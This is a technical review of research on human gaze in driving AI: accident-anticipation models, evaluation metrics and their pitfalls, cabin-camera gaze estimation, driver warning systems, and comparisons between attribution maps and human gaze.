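Fang and colleagues used DADA-2000's gaze recordings to measure when viewers first looked at the object that would crash. In videos where an object detector had found that object, they checked when the peak of the gaze map first landed on it. They compared this moment with the start of the accident window, which they define as the frame in which half of the object has come into view.

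Viewers usually looked at the object slightly after that frame. Of the 26 accident types in the analysis, the average delay was longest when the camera car hit a motorbike, at 13 frames, or 0.43 seconds. When a motorbike scraped a truck, viewers looked at the crash object before the window started. The accident in a DADA-2000 video happens on average 1.66 seconds after the first sign of it, according to *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2025). Even the longest average delay would therefore typically leave more than a second before the accident.

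That is encouraging, but looking at an object doesn't mean recognising it as a danger. Viewers may already have been watching the car ahead before it braked. DADA-2000's grouping of videos by accident type may also have helped them.

Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *BADAS*, measured recognition more directly. Ten people with defensive-driving certificates watched collisions and marked when they would have started defensive action. Across 726 events, the median mark was 1.70 seconds before impact, and 90% of the marks fell between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds. A predictor that warns much earlier than this is either better than trained people or reacting to something other than the accident.

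### Why a long warning can be a bad sign

Accident predictors typically score each video frame for how likely an accident is and sound an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually report how accurate the alarms are and how early they come.

Average precision measures accuracy. Here, precision is the share of alarms that are followed by an accident, and recall is the share of accidents for which there was an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lets in more false alarms. Average precision summarises the whole range:

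$$\mathrm{AP} = \int_0^1 P(R)\,dR$$

Suppose a model gives four clips scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the first and third contain accidents. A threshold just below 0.9 catches one accident with no false alarms, so precision is 1. Catching the second accident requires a threshold just below 0.6, which also flags one safe clip, so precision falls to 2/3. The average precision is the mean of these two values, 0.83.

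Time-to-accident measures how early the alarm comes:

$$\mathrm{TTA} = \max(0,\; t_{\text{accident}} - t_{\text{alarm}})$$

Here $t_{\text{alarm}}$ is the first moment at which the score passes the threshold. Many papers also report the mean time-to-accident over all thresholds.

A model that always sounds the alarm gets the longest possible warning time. In this invented example, every clip lasts five seconds, and any accident starts four seconds in:

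| Alarm | Clips with accidents | Average precision | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 4 s |
| Always on | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 4 s |
| Only from 1.5 s before each accident | Either | 1 | 1.5 s |

A useless alarm that sounds constantly has a longer warning time than a useful one, so warning times mean little without a measure of accuracy. Average precision can also mislead, because the constant alarm scores 0.9 if nine tenths of the clips contain accidents. AUC, which here compares clips with and without accidents, avoids this problem because a constant score always gives 0.5.

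A model can warn early and still be poor at telling dangerous videos from safe ones. Goldshmidt and colleagues tested DSTA, a predictor from 2022, on Nexar, a dashcam dataset in which half of the test videos contain a collision or near-collision. DSTA's mean warning time was 9.8 seconds, twice that of their own model, BADAS-Open. But its average precision was 0.53 and its AUC 0.54, both barely above chance, compared with 0.86 and 0.88 for BADAS-Open.

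Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter way to measure warning time. An alarm counts only if it comes after the first sign of the accident, because an earlier alarm is probably a reaction to something unrelated. A missed accident counts as zero seconds, and the measure excludes thresholds that produce false alarms in more than 10% of cases. Under these rules, no model could average more than 1.66 seconds on DADA-2000. Most of the warning times below are much longer because they were measured with the older method.

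### Gaze as an extra training target

*Cognitive Accident Prediction in Driving Scenes* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct test of whether gaze helps. Its model, CAP, was trained on DADA-2000. CAP converts each frame into features that two branches share. One branch predicts the probability of an accident, and the other reconstructs the map of where people looked in that frame. To reconstruct the map well, the features have to keep information about the places people looked at, which may also be the places that matter for predicting an accident.

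Training minimises a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{gaze}} + 5\,L_{\text{accident}}$$

$L_{\text{gaze}}$ is the KL divergence between the recorded and reconstructed gaze maps, added up over the frames. For a clip with an accident, the second part is:

$$L_{\text{accident}} = -\sum_t e^{-\max(0,\;t_a - t)}\,\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the predicted probability of an accident at time $t$, and $t_a$ is the time at which the accident window starts, with $t$ and $t_a$ in seconds. The penalty for a low probability has a weight of 1 at the start of the window and $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, two seconds earlier, when there is less evidence of the accident. For a clip without an accident, the loss is the ordinary $-\sum_t \log(1-p_t)$.

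CAP also learns from written descriptions of the scenes, but it needs neither gaze nor text after training, so a car would need only its camera. *Traffic Accident Anticipation via Driver Attention Auxiliary* describes a similar model trained with gaze but not text.

Fang and colleagues trained CAP with and without the gaze task and tested both versions on video alone:

| | Average precision | AUC | Warning time, threshold 0.5 | Mean warning time |
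|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gaze | 0.701 | 0.774 | 3.74 s | 4.28 s |
| With gaze | 0.744 | 0.833 | 4.02 s | 4.50 s |

The two versions of the network differ only in the gaze task, and the version with the task did better on every measure. This is good evidence that the task helped this network, but the improvements on two of the measures are less impressive than they look.

The test set has 608 clips with accidents and 207 without. A model that gave every clip the same score would have an average precision of about 0.746, the share of clips with accidents. CAP with gaze reaches 0.744, and CAP without gaze scores lower. An AUC of 0.833 on this mix of clips would normally go with an average precision above 0.9, so Fang and colleagues probably calculated the two measures differently. They warn that average precision depends heavily on the share of clips without accidents. The AUC is more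 believable, and by that measure the gaze task helped CAP correctly rank about six more out of every 100 pairs of one accident clip and one safe clip.

The warning times are harder to believe. Fang and colleagues count them back from the start of the accident window, when the object that will crash comes into view. A warning time of 4.02 seconds in a five-second clip means the alarm typically sounded near the start of the clip, long before that object was visible. Some early alarms may be reactions to a risky setting, such as a crowded junction. But under Zhao and colleagues' rule, every alarm this early would be false, and the extra 0.28 seconds would be no improvement.

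The way the clips were cut adds to the problem. Clips with and without accidents often come from the same video and share many frames, and a clip counts as safe if it ends before the accident window starts. An alarm on the same frame can therefore count as an early warning in one clip and a false alarm in another.

### Gaze as a guide to which features matter

Other predictors take a gaze map as an input and use it to weight each part of the picture. *AAT-DA* (Kumamoto, Ohtani and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer to compare the objects in the scene, and the gaze map makes it focus on those likely to be in an accident. If the map has higher values on a cyclist than on a parked van, the cyclist has more influence on the accident score. A separate gaze model has to make this map for every frame, so a car needs to run both models.

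*Eyes on the Road, Mind Beyond Vision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAMERA, which combines gaze maps with video and written descriptions. CAMERA also uses gaze to set its alarm threshold, which can vary between 0.3 and 0.7 depending on the complexity of the scene and on gaze entropy, a measure of how widely gaze is spread over the scene. This is meant to reduce false alarms on an empty motorway without missing hazards at a busy junction.

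Zhang and colleagues write that CAMERA learns how a driver's focus, or lack of it, affects the likelihood of an accident. DADA-2000, one of its test datasets, can't show this because its gaze data comes from people who watched the videos in a laboratory, not from the drivers. A scattered gaze map might mean that the viewers found the scene confusing, but it can't show that the driver was distracted.

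CAMERA would also need changes before it could run in a car. It processes the frames forwards and backwards in time, but a live system has no later frames. The written descriptions can include phrases such as "vehicle running red light", which may reveal that an accident is coming.

### DRIVE: choosing where to look

In the two approaches above, the gaze map doesn't depend on what the predictor has concluded so far. *DRIVE* (Bao, Yu and Kong, 2021) instead trains an agent that decides where to look next, as a person does. At each step, the agent outputs an accident score $a$ and the location of its next fixation.

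A saliency model trained on DADA-2000's gaze then makes two maps. The bottom-up map $S_{\text{bu}}$ comes from the full frame. The top-down map $S_{\text{td}}$ comes from a version of the frame that is sharp around the chosen fixation and blurred elsewhere, roughly as the eye would see it. The agent mixes the two:

$$S = (1-\rho)\,S_{\text{bu}} + \rho\,S_{\text{td}}, \qquad \rho = \min(m, a)$$

The constant $m$ limits the weight of the top-down map. With $m = 0.5$, an accident score of 0.2 gives that map a weight of 20%, and a score of 0.9 gives it 50%. Up to that limit, the agent concentrates more on the place it has chosen as the accident score rises. The mixed map then weights the image features that the agent uses for its next decision.

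The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which strengthens decisions that earn a high reward. It earns a reward at every step for a correct accident prediction, with larger rewards at earlier steps. It also earns a reward for choosing a fixation close to a recorded human one, but only after the accident has begun. Training therefore never directly uses human gaze to teach the agent where to look before the accident, when anticipation would be useful.

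Removing the fixation task lowered DRIVE's AUC on DADA-2000 from 0.723 to 0.619. This drop is larger than the one in CAP, but it is harder to interpret because the agent also loses the top-down map, while it keeps a saliency model trained on human gaze. The comparison shows that choosing fixations helped, but it gives little evidence of how the agent would perform without any gaze data. Replacing reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training lowered the AUC by a similar amount, to 0.640.

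A closer match to human gaze didn't make DRIVE better at predicting accidents:

| Limit on the top-down map, $m$ | AUC for accidents | Correlation with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.659 | 0.331 |
| 0.8 | 0.726 | 0.226 |
| 1.0 | 0.679 | 0.143 |

The setting that produced the best accident predictions matched human gaze less well than the first setting did. The agent may benefit from concentrating on one part of the picture, even if people would look elsewhere.

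Bao and colleagues also inverted or removed the mixed map during testing, and performance fell in both cases. They take this as evidence that the map causes the agent's predictions and can explain them. The drop shows that the agent relies on the map. But the agent was trained with the map, so removing it would probably disrupt the predictions even if a network trained without one could do just as well.

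DRIVE achieved its highest accident AUC on DAD, a dataset without gaze recordings. Bao and colleagues removed the fixation task and the top-down map, and the agent still reached 0.938, compared with 0.716 for the best earlier method they tested.

### Scanpaths and risk in still pictures

The order of fixations, which a gaze map leaves out, might also help a model judge risk. In *Active Vision in Driving*, Gou, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one system both to predict a scanpath (a sequence of fixations with their durations) and to judge whether the scene is risky.

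Their method is called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward, but nobody knows exactly what reward a driver's eyes are pursuing, so the system has to infer one:

1. A generator looks at the picture and the driving task, such as turning right, and produces five fixations.
2. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that each fixation came from a person.
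3. The generator receives a reward of $\log D$, so it earns more as its fixations become harder to tell from real ones.
4. A transformer combines the finished scanpath with features of the picture and the task, and classifies the scene as risky or safe.

With the scanpath, the system classified 88.3% of scenes correctly, and without it, 83.5%. Gou and colleagues then replaced their generator with other scanpath models. The second column gives the similarity between each model's scanpaths and people's, on a measure called ScanMatch:

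| Source of scanpath | Similarity to people | Accuracy for risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.835 |
| PathGAN | 0.053 | 0.677 |
| ScanDMM | 0.301 | 0.754 |
| Gazeformer | 0.374 | 0.854 |
| Gou and colleagues' generator | 0.414 | 0.883 |

The system generally judged risk better when the scanpaths were more human-like. But five of the six replacement models, including PathGAN and ScanDMM, made it less accurate than it was with no scanpath.

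All these accuracies are hard to interpret because the dataset's risky and safe frames (1,474 stills in total) come from different collections. A network could score well by learning to tell the collections apart, for example by their cameras or picture quality, without learning anything about risk. The gaze data could also reveal which collection a frame came from, because different numbers of people viewed the risky and safe frames. When Gou and colleagues removed the picture features from the risk judgement and kept the scanpath and the task, accuracy was still 86.1%, higher than with the picture and no scanpath, even though five fixations seem unlikely to contain more information about danger than the picture does.

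The generator also uses the recorded human gaze map for each frame, which a car would not have. Because the frames are stills, the system classifies whether a scene looks risky now and does not anticipate an event.

Gou and colleagues conclude that gaze and risk perception are mechanistically coupled in the driver's mind. The fact that an artificial network benefits from scanpaths can't establish this. The evidence would have to come from experiments on drivers, such as restricting where they can look and measuring whether their judgements of risk get worse.

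### Large video models without gaze

The best recent accident predictors in these comparisons don't use gaze, but start from large networks pretrained on ordinary video. BADAS, for example, is built on V-JEPA2, which was trained to predict hidden parts of videos. BADAS processes 16 frames at a time and outputs the probability of a collision. Goldshmidt and colleagues trained the open version on 1,500 videos and a commercial version on 40,000.

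Goldshmidt and colleagues also argue that older datasets train models for the wrong task, because many of the accidents in them don't involve the camera car, and a crash two lanes away shouldn't set off an alarm. The share of such accidents ranges from 40% to 92% depending on the dataset, and is about 40% in the part of DADA-2000 they checked. This affects gaze data too, because people watching such a video will probably look at the crash even though it doesn't threaten the camera car.

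Goldshmidt and colleagues did not compare BADAS with any predictor that uses gaze. They say they included only methods with public code, and that reinforcement-learning approaches such as DRIVE had none. Bao and colleagues' paper, however, gives an address for DRIVE's code and trained model.

Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan (2026) made such a comparison in *VAGNet*. VAGNet takes features of whole frames from VideoMAE-V2, another large video model, and uses a small trainable network to track how they change over time. It has no gaze input and doesn't detect objects separately. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan compared it with AAT-DA, which they had to rebuild from its published description because its code wasn't available. Their version closely matched the original's result on DAD.

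VAGNet's average precision was higher on all four datasets, but AAT-DA had much older image features, from the VGG16 network. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan also tested VAGNet with VGG16, which allows a fairer comparison. UString, a predictor from 2020, uses VGG16 and detected objects, as AAT-DA does, but no gaze:

| Model | Image features | Gaze | DAD | DoTA | DADA-2000 | Nexar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
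| UString | VGG16, with objects | No | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| AAT-DA | VGG16, with objects | Yes | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| VAGNet | VGG16, whole frame | No | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| VAGNet | VideoMAE-V2, whole frame | No | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

With the same kind of features, AAT-DA beats VAGNet on DAD and Nexar but loses to it on DoTA and DADA-2000. It beats UString on three of four datasets. Neither comparison isolates the effect of gaze, because the networks also differ in other ways. In the last two rows, which are closer to a controlled test, better video features raised average precision by 0.08 to 0.23. These gains are larger than the 0.04 gain from gaze in CAP, although the test sets differ.

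VAGNet's warning times need the same caution as CAP's. On Nexar, its mean warning time was 4.69 seconds, but the clips were five seconds long and ended with the accident.

Using a gaze map as an input also takes time. In Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan's tests, making the map took 0.085 seconds per frame, and AAT-DA processed only 8 frames a second, compared with 38 for VAGNet. A model like CAP avoids this delay because it can leave out the gaze branch after training.

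### What one ablation can prove

CAP's ablation changed only the gaze task, so it supports the claim that this task caused the improvement in CAP. It doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on the gaze being human. Any training target that highlights road users might have a similar effect. In DriverGaze360-Net, for example, much of the benefit of the object branch came from outlining objects of any kind. A good control for CAP would replace the gaze maps with object masks, or with gaze maps from other videos. If the object masks worked as well, recording gaze would be unnecessary for this purpose.

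A single comparison also can't show how much the result depends on other choices. With the gaze task in place, increasing the number of CAP's layers that combine text with video from one to three raised AUC from 0.766 to 0.833, slightly more than the gaze task added. It also lowered average precision from 0.772 to 0.744. Training each version several times from different random starting points would show how much scores vary by chance.

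The benefit may also shrink in a stronger network. CAP was trained on only 512 original videos in this experiment, so it had little data for learning which parts of a road scene matter, and gaze maps could supply that information. V-JEPA2 and VideoMAE-V2 may already represent much of it. To test this directly, researchers could add CAP's gaze task to BADAS-Open or VAGNet, keep everything else the same, and compare the results at a fixed false-alarm rate.

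Such a test should measure performance on rare hazards separately. BADAS-Open detects a smaller share of collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than with cars, and does worse still with animals, which its training videos did not cover. A person doesn't need to have seen a moose on the road before to look at one. *Mind the Gap* (Ryu and Wallraven) collects gaze recordings along with people's own accident predictions, which it uses to evaluate vision-language models. Gaze recordings could help most with hazards that appear in too few accident videos for a model to learn from those videos alone.

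## Can predicted gaze be used to warn a driver or redirect attention?

An accident predictor that uses only road video gives the same warning to a driver who is already braking for a cyclist as to one who is reading a message. A second camera, pointed at the driver, could tell the two apart. The complete system would work in a loop:

1. Estimate where the driver is looking from pictures of their face.
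2. Predict from the road video where a driver needs to look.
3. Compare the two, allowing for what the driver saw a moment ago.
4. Stay silent, warn the driver or show them where to look.

Step 1 is gaze estimation, which measures where this driver is looking now. Step 2 usually relies on gaze prediction, which estimates where drivers tend to look in such a scene. They are easy to confuse because both can produce a bright patch on the same image of the road.

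Researchers have worked on every step, but no published trial seems to have tested whether warnings based on predicted gaze change how people drive on real roads or prevent crashes.

### How well can a camera measure a driver's gaze?

*Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025), a simulator study, used a camera behind the steering wheel that took 60 infrared pictures a second. Software used them to calculate which way the driver's face and eyes were pointing and how far the eyes were open. Drivers don't have to wear anything, but the measurement is much less accurate than an eye tracker's.

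Sharma and Chakraborty (2026), in *SGAP-Gaze*, report an average error of 6.04 degrees for six drivers from the LBW dataset who were not in the model's training data. At a distance of 30 metres, that error is about 3 metres, nearly the width of a lane.

They also recorded drivers in dense traffic in Kanpur, India, and estimated where in a picture of the road each driver was looking. The average error was 96 pixels in a picture 1,280 pixels wide. When they divided the picture into seven vertical strips, the error was 83 pixels in the middle strip but 328 and 353 pixels in the outermost ones. Drivers looked at those two strips in less than 1% of the samples, so the average is a poor measure of accuracy when drivers look to the side.

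A warning system also has to work out which object the driver is looking at. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, divide an image of the road into objects and regions and score each by its distance from the estimated gaze point. They then adjust the scores with a weight for each category, from 1.5 for a person to 0.5 for the sky. The weights matter more when several objects or regions are close together.

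*TransGaze-Object* (Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty, 2026) identifies what a driver is looking at without estimating a gaze point. Its network compares features of the driver's face and eyes with the positions and sizes of the objects in the scene, then selects one object or the background.

| Study | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Laboratory, looking at highlighted objects in pictures | 96% |
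| Cao and colleagues | Real driving (LBW), all tested frames | 85% |
| Cao and colleagues | Real driving (LBW), road users, signs and lights | 80% |
| Cao and colleagues | Real driving (LBW), traffic lights only | 47% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Real driving in dense traffic, three new drivers | 59% |

The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because drivers were looking at the road surface in 86% of the tested frames. Always predicting "road" would have scored slightly higher. Cao and colleagues also calibrated the system for each recording, using 30% of that recording's frames. The 59% was measured on drivers who were not in the network's training data, in much busier scenes.

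In 12% of frames, Sharma and colleagues' network recorded a look at a vehicle, pedestrian or other traffic object as a look at the background, which could trigger an unnecessary warning. In 29%, it recorded the driver as looking at a traffic object they weren't looking at, which is more dangerous because it could suppress a warning they needed. When the researchers instead estimated a gaze point and checked which object it fell on, the figures were 23% and 26%, and overall accuracy was 51%. The network was more accurate because it made fewer of the less dangerous mistakes.

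These methods also mix some prediction into the measurement. The error of Sharma and Chakraborty's model fell from 105 to 96 pixels when it received the road picture as well as the driver's face and eyes. In Cao and colleagues' road test, the weights raised accuracy for traffic lights from 3% to 47%. The added prediction helps when the gaze estimate is slightly off, but if a driver is looking at a building just beside a traffic light, the weights favour the light. A system that compares measured gaze with predicted gaze will find too much agreement, because the measurement already reflects expectations about drivers.

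### Estimating what the driver is aware of

A driver who looked at a cyclist a second ago probably still knows roughly where the cyclist is. Gopinath and colleagues use the term "attended awareness" for the parts of a scene that someone has recently attended to and is probably still aware of. Their 2021 model, MAAD, takes the road video and a noisy gaze recording and produces a cleaned-up gaze map and an awareness map $M$, which gives each location a value from 0 to 1.

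Nobody can measure awareness directly, so Gopinath and colleagues trained the model with penalties that express assumptions about it. The awareness map incurs a penalty if:

- awareness is low where the person is looking;
- awareness does not fade at the expected rate;
- awareness of an object does not move with the object;
- the total amount of awareness changes between frames, since people's capacity is limited;
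- the map disagrees with ratings by human observers.

The penalty for fading is:

$$L_{\text{decay}} = \sum_{x,t}\big((1-\epsilon)\,M(x,t) - M(x,t+1)\big)^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of awareness that should disappear at each step. The model processes five frames a second, so if $\epsilon$ were 0.1 and this were the only penalty, awareness of the cyclist would fall from 1 to 0.59 after one second and 0.35 after two. But the penalties conflict, so the network learns a compromise between them.

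In one recording, a viewer had to read text that appeared over the driving video. At first the awareness map covered both the text and the car ahead. As the viewer kept reading, the car faded from the map.

For the ratings, observers watched clips of about ten seconds with the viewer's gaze marked on them, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the viewer was aware of a particular location. On a scale from 0 to 1, MAAD's mean squared error against these ratings was 0.138, compared with 0.425 for a simpler method that blurred past gaze points and moved them along with the scene.

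That comparison makes MAAD look better than it is, because predicting 0.5 every time would give an error of at most 0.25. MAAD's error is lower than that, but its predictions are still typically off by about one and a half steps on the five-point scale. When MAAD was trained without the observers' ratings, its error rose to 0.262, so the assumptions about looking and forgetting were not enough by themselves.

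Like the model, the observers had to infer awareness from gaze. The test therefore shows that MAAD can partly reproduce an observer's judgement, but not that it can identify what the viewer had noticed. Pausing the video and asking viewers what was in the scene and where would test the model more directly.

MAAD also uses the scene to correct noisy gaze measurements. This reduced the average error from 28 to 20 pixels when the gaze signal was poor, but increased it from 16 to 18 pixels when the signal was better. The correction is therefore useful only when the camera's estimate is bad enough.

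### A glance at the mirror

A driver's gaze can differ from a model's prediction without the driver making a mistake. For example, a driver on a motorway may be right to look at the left mirror for 0.8 seconds even when the model puts nearly all its probability on the road ahead.

A model that receives only road video has to average over everything the driver might be about to do:

$$p(\text{mirror}) = P(\text{change})\,p(\text{mirror}\mid\text{change}) + P(\text{keep})\,p(\text{mirror}\mid\text{keep})$$

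Lane changes to the left make up about 1.7% of DR(eye)VE's frames. Suppose drivers look at the left mirror 30% of the time during such a change and 2% of the time otherwise. Averaged over all frames, they look at it about 2.5% of the time, so a glance there during a lane change looks unusual. If the car's computer also receives the left indicator's signal, it can use the 30% figure instead.

The steering angle, or a navigation route that requires a lane change, would help in the same way. Information of this kind improved SCOUT's predictions during manoeuvres.

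Even if the driver plans to stay in the lane, the glance could be a routine check. A low probability means the glance is uncommon, not that it is unsafe. Conversely, a driver who changes lanes while staring straight ahead would match the video-only prediction but miss a car in the next lane. A system with information about the manoeuvre could detect the missing mirror check.

Whether the glance is dangerous also depends on what happens ahead during it. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (Biswas, Gideon and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to forward collision warnings, which sound when the car gets too close to the one in front. In an earlier study, 37 people drove cars with such warnings for four weeks. For 1,873 of the 2,033 warnings, observers rated the warning a nuisance or judged a crash unlikely.

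Biswas and colleagues assume that drivers who look away imagine the car ahead continuing at the speed at which they last saw it. They add this term to the distance at which the warning sounds:

$$\Delta D = \alpha\,(\hat v - v)$$

Here $\hat v$ is the speed of the car ahead when the driver last saw it, $v$ is its actual speed and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the car ahead keeps to 25 metres per second during the mirror glance, the warning distance stays the same. If it brakes to 21, and $\alpha$ is 2 seconds, the warning sounds 8 metres earlier. If it speeds up, the warning comes later. This method doesn't need to predict where drivers usually look, so an unusual glance is not a problem in itself.

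Biswas and colleagues report that accounting for the driver's attention may reduce false alarms and improve the timing of warnings. But they used only 60 recorded episodes, and people marked by hand when each driver was looking at the car ahead. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work with a cabin camera's errors, or how drivers would react to the new warnings.

### When should the system speak up?

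In *Observe Before You Alert*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a vision-language model, VLAlert, to choose once a second whether to stay silent, observe or alert.

VLAlert receives eight frames and writes a few words about the danger in each, such as "lead truck brakes hard". Small networks then use the model's internal values for those words to estimate the danger and choose whether to stay silent, observe or alert the driver. This choice also determines which frames the model receives next. They are spread over a long period after silence, to give context, and are recent and close together after an alert, to show fast movements. After observing, the model receives a mixture of both, so it can gather more evidence before it interrupts the driver.

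The main test used 1,219 dashcam videos, 794 of which contained a dangerous event. In most cases, an alert counted as correct if it came in the five seconds before the event.

| Model | Dangerous videos with an alert | Share of alert seconds that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| VLAlert | 88.4% | 18.8% |
| Open-BADAS, retrained on the same data | 88.2% | 18.4% |

More than four fifths of the seconds that VLAlert flagged needed no warning. The study's other scores imply that it flagged roughly 40% of the seconds in which no warning was needed. A driver would hear fewer alarms than there were flagged seconds, because VLAlert sounds an alarm only after two consecutive alert decisions and then waits three seconds before it can sound another. But ordinary driving contains far less danger than these videos, so an even smaller share of the alarms would probably be justified.

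The option to observe raised average precision only slightly, to 0.184, compared with 0.175 or 0.179 for versions that could only stay silent or alert.

Wang and colleagues also tested VLAlert on 221 recordings in which drivers took over from a driver-assistance system for safety reasons. VLAlert gave an alert in the five seconds before the takeover in 88.7% of them, compared with 74.2% for Open-BADAS. However, every recording contained a takeover, so a system that alerted constantly would have scored 100%.

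VLAlert has no cabin camera, so it would warn about the braking truck even if the driver had been watching it. Adding an estimate of the driver's awareness might remove some of these unnecessary warnings, but the researchers tested VLAlert only on recorded and simulated video, with no drivers receiving the warnings.

### Leading the eyes to a hazard

When a self-driving car asks for help, the driver may have been looking at a phone. Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring (2025), in *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting*, are concerned with cases in which the car has detected an object it can't identify. A driver who looks up and stares at the strange object might not notice that the next lane is occupied. They propose to guide the driver's gaze through several points:

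1. A cabin camera estimates where the driver is looking.
2. A separate detector, which the proposal takes for granted, supplies the location of the unidentified object.
3. A saliency model finds other places that matter because of that object, such as a car in the next lane.
4. The system plans a path from the driver's current gaze through those places to the object.
5. A head-up display, which projects images onto the windscreen, shows a series of cues along the path. Sounds and changes of colour indicate urgency.

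All of this is a proposal. Shleibik and colleagues have yet to build a prototype or test it on drivers.

The detour would also delay the driver's first look at the object. At the usual pace of eye movements, two intermediate stops would add roughly 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 12 to 19 metres. The delay might be worthwhile if it stops the driver from swerving into another car, but only an experiment could show that. The experiment could be done in a simulator. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), for example, describes two studies that tracked drivers' gaze while varying where and when a takeover request appeared.

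Ma, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Mixed-Reality for Enhancing Driver Warning Systems*, tested visual cues, sounds and a combination of both. They found no significant differences in how demanding the task was for drivers, but with six participants they could easily have missed a difference.

The best evidence that guiding gaze can change driving comes from an older study, *Gaze Guidance Reduces the Number of Collisions with Pedestrians* (Pomarjanschi, Dorr and Barth, 2012). In it, 30 people drove through a simulated city while doing distracting tasks such as counting the floors of buildings. Some pedestrians unexpectedly stepped into the road or came close to it. For half of the drivers, four red rays pointed to the pedestrian if the driver wasn't looking there, and disappeared as soon as the driver looked.

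Drivers with the cues took 0.38 seconds on average to first look at the pedestrian, compared with 0.49 seconds for drivers without them. The drivers with cues also had significantly fewer collisions.

The simulator's designers had scripted the dangerous pedestrians, so the system never had to predict who would step out. A real system would sometimes highlight harmless pedestrians and miss dangerous ones, and drivers might learn to ignore it. The cars were also limited to about 30 km/h, and each driver repeated every route three times. *Simple gaze-contingent cues guide eye movements*, a related paper, calls the results encouraging but hard to transfer to the real world, and notes that choosing where to guide someone's gaze is also a challenge.

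### Using gaze to save computing power

Predicted gaze could also direct a car's computing resources. Most neural driving models process the whole scene with equal weight, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). Suppose a car kept full resolution only for the tenth of the image where drivers are most likely to look, and shrank the rest to a quarter of its width and height. It would process about 16% as many pixels.

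Predicting gaze also takes time. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan measured 0.085 seconds per frame to make gaze maps, which would by itself limit a car to processing about 12 frames a second. A smaller gaze model would help, but no one seems to have published a measurement of a net saving from predicted human gaze in driving.

The high-resolution region doesn't have to follow human gaze. *Policy-based Foveated Imaging and Perception* (2026) describes a camera sensor that takes high-resolution images of regions chosen by a separate program. This reduces the data before processing begins. *Foveation* (2026), a review, argues that copying the eye matters less than finding out when uneven resolution makes perception more efficient and effective. One important test for a car would be whether it still detects a child at the edge of the image, where the gaze model predicted that nobody would look.

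## Does matching human gaze show that an AI model uses the right evidence?

An accident predictor might sound an alarm because a motorbike is pulling out, or because the accident videos it was trained on happened to show a lot of wet streets. Researchers can't tell which from its accuracy on similar videos, so they compute an attribution map of what most influenced the prediction and compare it with a map of where people looked. Even if both maps highlight the motorbike, the network may not have used the right evidence.

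That conclusion holds only if the attribution map is accurate, people look at the evidence that matters, and the network responds to the motorbike for the same reason people do.

### How attribution maps work

Input × Gradient starts from the gradient, which is how fast the network's score would change if a pixel's value changed slightly. It then multiplies each gradient by the value of its pixel:

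$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $S$ is the network's score for "accident", and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A pixel with a value of 0.8 and a gradient of 0.5 gets an attribution of 0.4, and a pixel with a value of 0 gets 0 whatever its gradient.

Grad-CAM uses the features of a late layer instead of the pixels. Each feature $k$ has its own coarse map $A_k$, with $U \times V$ cells. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature's map to get a weight for that feature, then adds up the weighted maps:

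$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{UV}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(u,v)} \qquad G = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

Suppose a feature that responds to motorbikes has a weight of 0.5, and one that responds to empty road has −0.2. A cell where the two features have values of 4 and 0 gets $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. A cell with values of 0 and 3 would get −0.6, but Grad-CAM replaces negative results with 0, so the map shows only evidence for an accident.

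Human gaze is a convenient reference for attribution maps because nobody knows in advance what a correct map looks like. Asking a vision-language model where people would look, as Wang and Vallejo did, doesn't show whether the model uses the right evidence, because it can predict gaze without basing its own decisions on the same places.

### An early comparison with drivers' gaze

In *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, Karim, Li and Qin (2021) compared a crash predictor's Grad-CAM maps with human gaze. Volunteers watched 100 five-second dashcam videos, half of which contained a crash. The maps had an NSS of 1.23 on the crash videos and 0.50 on the others. Karim and colleagues suggest that when there is no risk, the network's map scatters over the scene, while people still have to look somewhere.

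They conclude that the network focuses on the most salient regions "just like a human does". But they also tried three other ways of making maps for the same network, and the NSS on crash videos ranged from 0.10 to 1.23. They chose Grad-CAM and a close variant as the best explanations partly because these matched gaze, so they can't also use that match as evidence that the network resembles people. They didn't include a centre-bias baseline either, so some of the match may come from both maps favouring the middle of the frame.

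The timing of the alarms also gives reason for doubt. *A Gaze Data-based Comparative Study to Build a Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Karim and Qin, 2022) appears to analyse the same recordings, although it reports six volunteers who watched everything twice and the earlier paper reports twelve. On average, viewers first fixated on an object involved in the crash 0.81 seconds after it appeared and 2.61 seconds before the crash, so these objects appeared about 3.4 seconds before the crash. At the threshold that caught 80% of crashes, the network's alarm came 4.50 seconds before the crash, about a second earlier than that.

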